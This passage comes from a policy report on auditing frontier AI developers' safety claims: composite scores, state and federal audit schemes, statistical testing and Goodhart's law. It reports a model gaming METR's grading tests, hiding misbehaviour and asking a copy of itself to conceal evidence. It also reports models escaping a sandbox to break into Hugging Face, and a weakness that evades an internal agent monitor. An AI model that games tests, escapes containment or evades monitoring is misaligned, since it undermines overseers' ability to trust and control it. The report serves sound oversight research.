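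The Illinois fines are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the highest fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. Illinois can fine a developer for each violation, but it would take 200 repeat violations at the top rate to reach the European maximum.

### Auditing compliance and auditing risk

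A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a rule, or its own policy, required. A risk audit assesses how likely the developer's models are to cause serious harm, and how bad that harm could be. A developer with excellent testing could fail a compliance audit for repeatedly publishing documents late, while Larkfield could pass one with a dangerous model if its framework were undemanding. Compliance audits can detect policy–practice decoupling, but they're poorly suited to detecting means–ends decoupling.

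Lawmakers had practical reasons to start with compliance, which an auditor can check with a rule and a set of records. Measuring risk requires tests that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most.

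CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, objected even to the narrower Illinois audit because it feared that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection is stronger against a compulsory risk audit, since checking whether Larkfield published a report takes little judgement, although assessing its internal controls takes more. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Latham & Watkins is less confident that there will be enough qualified auditors, at least in the short term, because accountants may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

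Illinois does not require a score, but a developer that publishes a misleading one could violate Section 10, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with that section. Suppose Larkfield advertises a score of 93 for resisting requests about biological weapons but omits much worse results from tests in which the model used software tools. Even though the score is accurate, the Attorney General could argue that it misleads. Larkfield could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The state would then face the same difficulty as the tax and accounting regulators McBarnet describes.

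### Promises to the White House

The American federal government relies on voluntary commitments. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. Each company promises to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

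The Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the auditor assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so this too is closer to a compliance audit than a risk audit. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no stated duty to show the findings to the government or the public. Results from different companies may also be hard to compare because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the Accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

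CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a 3 December White House statement that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

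In its current form, the Accord could not replace the Illinois audit because it has no incident reporting requirements. Illinois will let a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's Act only if that document has equivalent requirements for audits and incident reports.

A separate federal scheme lets the government review advanced models before release, again only if the developer volunteers. President Trump ordered officials in June to write the framework for these reviews, and they finished it by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish it. If the framework stays private, outsiders can't know what the government tests or what a good result means.

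Congress is considering stronger measures. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers hire. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, Trahan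 will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will have a majority in both chambers.

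## Can each component be checked on its own?

A regulator that obtained every number behind a composite score would still have to check whether they were right. Most components fall into five categories: tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, tests of the model's own conduct, information security, and governance. An outsider with a few weeks' access to the model can repeat some of these checks, but others depend on records and conversations inside the company.

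### Dangerous capabilities

The claim here is usually that a model can't do something, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies and found capability thresholds in nine. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has to add protections, so the component records whether a model has reached it.

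*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common ways for developers to support the claim. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough. If the new model does worse on biology questions, the developer infers that it adds little risk. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe novices lack and would need to make a weapon. In a threat simulation, novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares the two groups' success rates.

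An auditor can question each method on different grounds. The comparison depends on whether the older model was correctly judged safe, and the bottleneck test on whether the experts chose the right bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids both assumptions, but it takes much longer, and a study with few participants can easily miss a real effect.

To repeat any of these tests, an auditor needs a version of the model without its safeguards, because otherwise a refusal may look like inability. The auditor also needs the software tools and instructions that the developer used, and enough time to try better ones. Trying to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared covered it. A success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave up too early, or that the model recognised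 the test and held back. A developer that wants a low result has a reason not to try hard. A capability component therefore means little unless the developer reports how many attempts the testers made, with what tools and over how many hours.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even when tester and developer agree on what the model did, the result can depend on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds half the time.

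GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
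|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other evidence that included test results shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. But calculating a composite score requires a number. If the score deducted points for time horizons above 24 hours, the model would keep its points under the first rule and lose them under the other two.

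METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring how well a model does its assigned task. It makes less sense for a safety score, because extracting hidden information from a computer system is itself a dangerous ability. An auditor can address this with fairly little work by asking for the result under each plausible rule and the number of attempts whose score depends on the rule. If the component crosses a threshold under one rule but not another, the scorer should report that the result is unsettled.

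### A faulty test

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Pro gives models programming tasks from real software projects and runs hidden tests on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for an older test that had become unreliable, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July.

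OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led OpenAI to change its view. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In the second, five experienced software engineers looked at each task, which identified 249, or 34.1%.

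Some of the hidden tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so correct solutions failed, while others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Some instructions omitted a requirement or misled the model. Some of these flaws raise the score and others lower it, and an auditor can't assume that they cancel out.

The best pass rate on the same 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the engineers considered 249 tasks broken, which leaves only 482. At least 105 of the passes were therefore on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and so could models having seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied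 solutions from the projects' histories.

Rerunning SWE-bench Pro would have reproduced the developer's number without exposing any of this, so the auditor has to read a sample of the tasks and the model's answers. OpenAI's audit may have missed faults, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged. But AI agents did much of the work, which is encouraging because a regulator could use the same method to check the tests behind a score more often than human reviewers could alone.

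### Safeguards and the rule of three

A safeguard component is a claim about the system as customers use it, for example that it gives harmful help in response to no more than 0.1% of dangerous requests. To check this, the auditor needs access to the model with every safeguard running. Turning the filters on and off separately also helps the auditor see which ones prevent harmful help. The auditor can repeat the check by writing new prompts of the same kind.

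How many prompts are enough? Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that an auditor sends n independent prompts. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a model gives no harmful help in n test prompts, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If Larkfield's model has no failures in 1,000 prompts, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, which does not support a claim of 0.1%. Supporting that claim would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so Larkfield would then need roughly 4,700 prompts.

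The prompts also have to be independent. If Larkfield produces its 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals 100 times each, and the model responds the same way to every version of an original, the test yields only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10%.

The auditor must also know about every run of the test. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 3,000 prompts. If Larkfield runs the test 14 times with new prompts each time, it has about an even chance of getting at least one such result to report. If the grading software misses one harmful response in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), so a claim of 0.1% requires about 3,750 prompts with no harmful responses detected.

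The larger problem is that the bound holds only for prompts of the kind tested. Attackers adapt their prompts to whatever works, like the attack tool that Ghosh and colleagues describe, instead of choosing them at random. Even an attacker who never improved would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, if each had a 0.1% chance of success. A safeguard component should therefore include both the failure rate on ordinary prompts and the time that skilled attackers needed to get through. An auditor can repeat the timed test with a new team of attackers, though the result will depend on who they are.

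No prompt test covers theft of the model, which belongs under information security.

### The model's own conduct

Conduct tests check for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying to users, sabotaging a task or evading a monitor. The auditor needs records of what the model did during long tasks and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The auditor can repeat the test by building new situations in which bad conduct would be useful to the model.

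The rule of three also applies here, but the result is less reassuring. If a developer finds no sabotage in 3,000 test situations, the true rate could still be high enough to cause up to 1,000 cases in a million real tasks. The test situations are also artificial, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave better than it otherwise would.

A composite score that simply rewards fewer observed lies can't distinguish an honest model from one that hides its lies well. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI told METR about incidents, including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR took some reassurance from this, since a developer that catches such behaviour would probably also catch worse. But it said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because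 they might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to determine whether they have by testing a model before release, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let two outside groups examine its tests and models more closely. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own conduct tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a longer project on whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a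 model's reasoning would notice it.

### Information security and governance

The main information security claim is that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison addressed this. To check the claim, an auditor needs to see who has access to the weights and how the company records that access, and then needs permission to try to break in. A second team can repeat the attack later. But a failed attack shows only that the team's methods didn't work at the time, and a government's intelligence service may have better ones. The auditor also can't publish much of the evidence, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief.

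A security component also has to cover the company's own AI agents, because they now write code and run experiments on the same systems that hold the model weights. It has to address what the agents can access and who would notice if they misused that access.

Governance components concern people, for instance whether the safety team can actually stop a release. All twelve policies had some accountability arrangement, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The evidence is release checklists, decision records and interviews with staff in different departments.

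Some of these checks are easy to repeat. Suppose Larkfield's policy requires a safety officer to sign off every release, and the officer skipped two of last year's twelve. An auditor who examines four releases at random has a 42% chance of missing both. With so few releases, it makes sense to examine them all. The signatures can't show whether the officer read the test results, or had already learned from a colleague that they had to approve the release. Interviews may reveal this if staff can speak freely and the auditor can choose whom to interview.

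### Is the tested model the one people use?

All the model tests assume that the auditor and the public are using the same system. The systems can differ for innocent reasons, because developers update their models often and may serve a compressed version to save money. A dishonest developer could also give the auditor a more cautious model.

An auditor with access to the company's servers can compute a cryptographic hash of the model's weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the weights in public use. This is a strong check on the file, but it doesn't cover the instructions and filters around the model, and the auditor still has to confirm that the servers are running that file.

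An auditor can compare the behaviour of the tested copy and the public service from outside. A model's answers to the same question vary, and the pattern of variation differs from one model to another. Suppose an auditor asks each of them 1,000 times, with the same settings, to pick a number from one to ten. The tested copy picks seven 40% of the time, and the public service picks it 33% of the time. If the two models were identical, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. If each were asked only 100 times, the same gap would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so it would not show that the models differ. In practice, an auditor would combine many questions of this kind into a statistical signature.

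If the signatures don't match, something has changed, though the change may not matter for safety. Matching signatures are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a small adjustment might affect only answers about pathogens. The auditor should therefore include some prompts from the safety tests and send them through ordinary customer accounts so that the developer can't recognise them. The auditor should also repeat the comparison after each update. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use such signatures from their second assurance level upwards, which implies that an audit at the lowest level might examine the wrong model.

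### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define their AI Assurance Levels by how long an audit lasts, what the auditor can see and what kind of deception could still succeed:

| Level | Length | Access | Can detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model from outside, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
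| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; test logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything, with authority to examine any area of concern | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

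A level 1 auditor can rerun Larkfield's refusal test with new questions but can't discover that Larkfield has moved its software tools into another product, because the audit covers one system and relies heavily on what the company says about the rest. A level 2 auditor might hear about the other product in an interview. The auditor has the authority to look for it only at level 3 and above.

The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Its auditor can demand unredacted documents, which resembles level 2, but has no explicit right to use the model, which even level 1 requires.

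Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they stress that these figures are loose. A $5 million audit would take 0.025% of a developer's $20 billion annual revenue. Paying for audits seems a smaller obstacle than finding enough qualified people to do them.

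### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach because many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally, which evaluators can't see from outside. An evaluator on the premises can follow up an odd result the same day and compare what managers say with what the systems do. Working on site can also be more secure, because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive access credentials over the internet.

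The first two attempts, both in 2026, were small. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that made the system misclassify agents' activity and made monitoring much less likely. METR thought this weakness would be very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who read only documents would probably have passed the monitoring system.

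In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

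Both companies have since agreed to more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people and works on much the same terms that Amodei had proposed, including the right to publish without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The evaluator's tier therefore matters when judging a claim that outsiders have checked a component.

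OpenAI's programme, which began in November, is narrower. It divides the work among Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that will analyse models during training. OpenAI says it is offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such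 assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That seems right, though the programme may still work well for checking a component that OpenAI has already named, such as its conduct tests. It is less suited to finding something OpenAI left out, because such discoveries usually start with an unplanned conversation. The terms usefully allow Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to see how much it could check.

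Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A regulator that relied on these assessments for a score would need a similar schedule, because an assessment lasting three weeks or six days can reveal a fault but can't show that a system works all year.

### Incident reports as a test of the score

If safety scores are meaningful, developers with high scores should have fewer serious incidents. The new state laws will produce incident reports that regulators could in principle compare with the scores, but regulators will probably learn very little from the comparison for several years.

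Part of the reason is chance. Suppose five well-rated developers each have a serious incident once in ten years on average, and five poorly rated ones each have one every five years. The score is then a good guide, since the poorly rated developers are twice as risky. But the well-rated group would average only half an incident a year in total, and the poorly rated group one. If incidents happen independently, the well-rated group would have at least as many as the poorly rated group in about 53% of years, so judging the score on one year's incidents would be about as reliable as tossing a coin.

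The other difficulty is that companies report only the incidents they notice. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That count can't be compared with other developers' totals unless they look equally hard for incidents. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic at first failed to detect incidents in which its own models gained access to other organisations' systems during testing. METR credited OpenAI for its extensive internal monitoring, which had revealed incidents. A score that deducted points for each reported incident would give developers a reason to monitor less.

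Incidents are more useful for disproving a particular component. If Larkfield scores 95 for containing its agents and one of them gets out by a route that the test's designers assumed was closed, that one case shows the component was wrong, provided someone finds out what happened. In July 2026 METR published an outline of the questions that an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. A regulator could require such an investigation after each serious incident and have the scorer state which components should have indicated the risk.

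### Risks that fall between components

The Hugging Face break-in would have been hard to attribute to any single component, because it required a model capable of the attack, a disposition to carry it out, a test environment with an escape route, and monitoring that failed to stop it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, although Apollo conducts embedded evaluations and so has an interest in the conclusion.

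Component scores also don't measure whether safeguards fail together. Suppose two developers each have three layers of protection (trained refusals, a filter and a monitor), and each layer stops 99% of harmful requests when tested alone. At the first developer, the layers fail independently, so one harmful request in a million gets past all three. At the second, the same 1% of requests get past every layer because one trick defeats all three. Both developers score 99 on every component, so any average of the scores is 99, as is the minimum, even though the second developer's system is 10,000 times as likely to let a harmful request through.

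An auditor can tell the two developers apart by attacking the whole system with every layer running. A few hundred varied attempts would very likely expose the second developer. By the rule of three, though, confirming the first developer's figure would take about three million attempts without a successful attack.

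## How do safety measures for AI come apart from safety?

A component of a composite score can be accurate when an auditor checks it but become less informative once a licence or contract depends on it. Goodhart's law covers several ways this can happen, and a regulator needs to know which one is happening because the remedies differ.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. The regressional form comes from measurement error. A test score partly reflects the quality being tested and partly luck, so picking the highest scores tends to pick lucky ones. Suppose a regulator tests many models for resistance to jailbreaks, and real differences and chance contribute equally to the spread of scores. If both follow a bell curve, a model that scores 10 points above average can be expected to be only about 5 points better than average. *Embedded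 Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, compares this to picking basketball players by height alone. It suggests that this form is the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the test is can correct for it. The correction improves the estimate but can't identify which high scorers were lucky.

Extremal Goodhart arises when people push a measure outside the range in which it used to work. Among models that refuse 60% to 90% of dangerous requests, a higher rate probably means that fewer people get dangerous help. But a developer might reach 99.9% by making its model refuse anything that mentions a virus, and doctors and researchers might then switch to models with weaker safeguards. Measuring instruments can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. Similarly,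 in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, 11 of the 22 models with a jailbreak score refused every request, so the test could not rank those 11, even though some might resist a cleverer attacker better than others.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has an example involving reward models, which are AI systems that predict how highly people would rate an answer and that developers use to train other models. Informative answers are often long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training with it then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if carefully trained models tend to add warnings to risky answers, a scorer might count warnings towards a safety score, and developers could then add them to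 answers that are just as dangerous as before.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Larkfield was such an adversary when it trained its model on the published requests. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. Similarly, if a safety score gave developers points for every dangerous flaw they fixed before release, they could earn points by leaving easily fixed flaws in early versions.

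The model itself can also be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said the models it studied were not capable enough for this to be expected, but warned that later models might be. By 2026, evaluators had caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers from METR's tests.

The damage from optimizing a safety measure depends partly on how large the measure's rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or roughly how often very large errors occur. If a test is never wrong by more than a few points, chasing the top score mostly wastes effort. If it occasionally rates a dangerous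 model as nearly perfect, the highest scores may belong mainly to dangerous models, and rewarding those scores then makes matters worse.

### Rewarding one task among several

A score also affects the work it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her students test answers to improve her own performance rating.

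To apply their model to Larkfield, suppose its safety team will put in ten units of effort without any reward, because the staff care about the work and an accident would be bad for business. The team spends s units on a scored activity, improving refusals, and u units on an unscored one, looking for risks nobody has thought of. The team doesn't mind how it splits the ten units, so it follows the regulator's wishes. Let the benefit to the public be s × u, so neither activity is worth anything without the other.

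| Reward for a higher score | Scored effort (s) | Unscored effort (u) | Public benefit (s × u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the regulator asks for an even split | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Small | Just over 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Large enough to bring out two more units | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Even a small reward leads Larkfield to move all its effort to the measured task, because it gains from each unit it moves and loses nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that when the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same effort, the best contract pays a fixed amount with no bonus, even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

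Few developers are so indifferent to how they spend their effort, and the two activities may compete only in part. For that case the model gives a formula. If the score contains no measurement error, or the developer doesn't mind risk, then:

Best reward per unit of scored effort = B₁ − d × B₂

Suppose one more unit of scored effort is worth 3 to the public and one more unit of unscored effort is worth 4. If each extra scored unit displaces half an unscored unit, the best reward for a scored unit is 1, far less than the 3 it is worth. If it displaces three-quarters of a unit, the best reward is zero. If it instead adds half an unscored unit, the best reward rises to 5. A noisy score pulls the best reward closer to zero when the developer dislikes risk.

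A regulator would therefore want to know whether scored and unscored safety work compete. Building a monitoring system to pass a test may well lead engineers to problems that no one had listed, but spending months polishing answers to known prompts probably won't. I know of no general rule, and d may differ between components.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence from outside AI that fits their model. When individual sales were hard to measure, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, who usually have weaker incentives than independent agents. Besides reducing the reward, an employer in the model can restrict competing activities, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another on fixed pay. Larkfield could likewise assign separate staff to search for unknown risks, with a budget that doesn't depend on the score. The same executives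 would still set both this budget and the one for scored work, so an auditor should compare spending on the two before and after the score takes effect.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can improve its published score without improving any model by testing several versions and reporting only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that this was possible on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The Arena let some developers test versions privately, then choose which to publish. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

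To measure the advantage of private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a developer that published only the better result would still have ranked four places higher. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers' simulations also found a gain, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

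Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety. Several of the researchers disclosed that they also worked at Cohere, whose models competed in the ranking. The researchers did not have the scores of other developers' private versions, so their evidence shows that Meta could have published the version that scored highest by luck, but not that it did. Developers often finish training with several candidate models and need some way to choose between them.

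Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit the number of versions a developer can test privately at once to, for example, three. A safety regulator could require developers to register each test in advance, including the model version and the measure they will report. An auditor could then look for registered tests with no published result. Finding unregistered tests would be much harder and would require access to the developer's logs and staff.

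### Training on material close to the test

Testing also gives developers material to train on, because they receive the questions that testers send to models on their servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Testing more versions brings in more data. When the researchers increased the number of their own versions from one to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

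To measure how much such data helps, they then trained a model on mixtures with different proportions of Arena data and evaluated it on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions. As the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a comparison model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training helped only a little on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mostly become better at this kind of test.

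Training on similar material differs from contamination, in which the test's own questions or answers get into the training data. Contamination can be accidental, because developers train on large parts of the internet, which include many tests. Training on similar material can be legitimate, since a model that has practised refusing dangerous requests may refuse more of them in use. The experiment shows that such training can raise a score, but not which developers have used it for that purpose.

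An auditor can measure how much of a model's improvement carries over to new requests without determining the developer's motive. After training, Larkfield's model refused 93% of the published requests but would have refused only about 84% of new ones, so about nine points of its score came from familiarity with the test. The new requests should come from a different source, because the model would still be partly familiar with reworded versions of the old ones. Regulators can also keep the test requests hidden, though this has its own drawbacks.

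### When capability counts as safety

Some tests described as safety tests mainly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how common such tests were, using 26 chat models of the time. They gave each model a capability score based on its results in general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

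| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
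| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could therefore expect to do better on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing", and note that it can be unintentional. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a question-answering test as a safety result when the test's designers had included it only for comparison with a test of bias.

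The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score in language models, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

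A safety quality can matter even if its test scores correlate strongly with general capability, and a weak correlation doesn't prove that the test is good. But a composite score is risky if a developer can earn safety points without doing any safety work. If most components correlate with capability as ETHICS does, the score will favour the most capable models, which could also do the most damage if misused.

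Later research suggests that these correlations are unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure among its original 21 models, but +0.07 among 19 added later and −0.16 for all 40. Within single organisations, the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of tests for models that act on their own, reports preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. It also found that agents often recognise an unsafe action and take it anyway, so a test of moral knowledge like ETHICS may be a poor guide to how they behave. A scorer would have to recalculate the correlations for its own components using current models.

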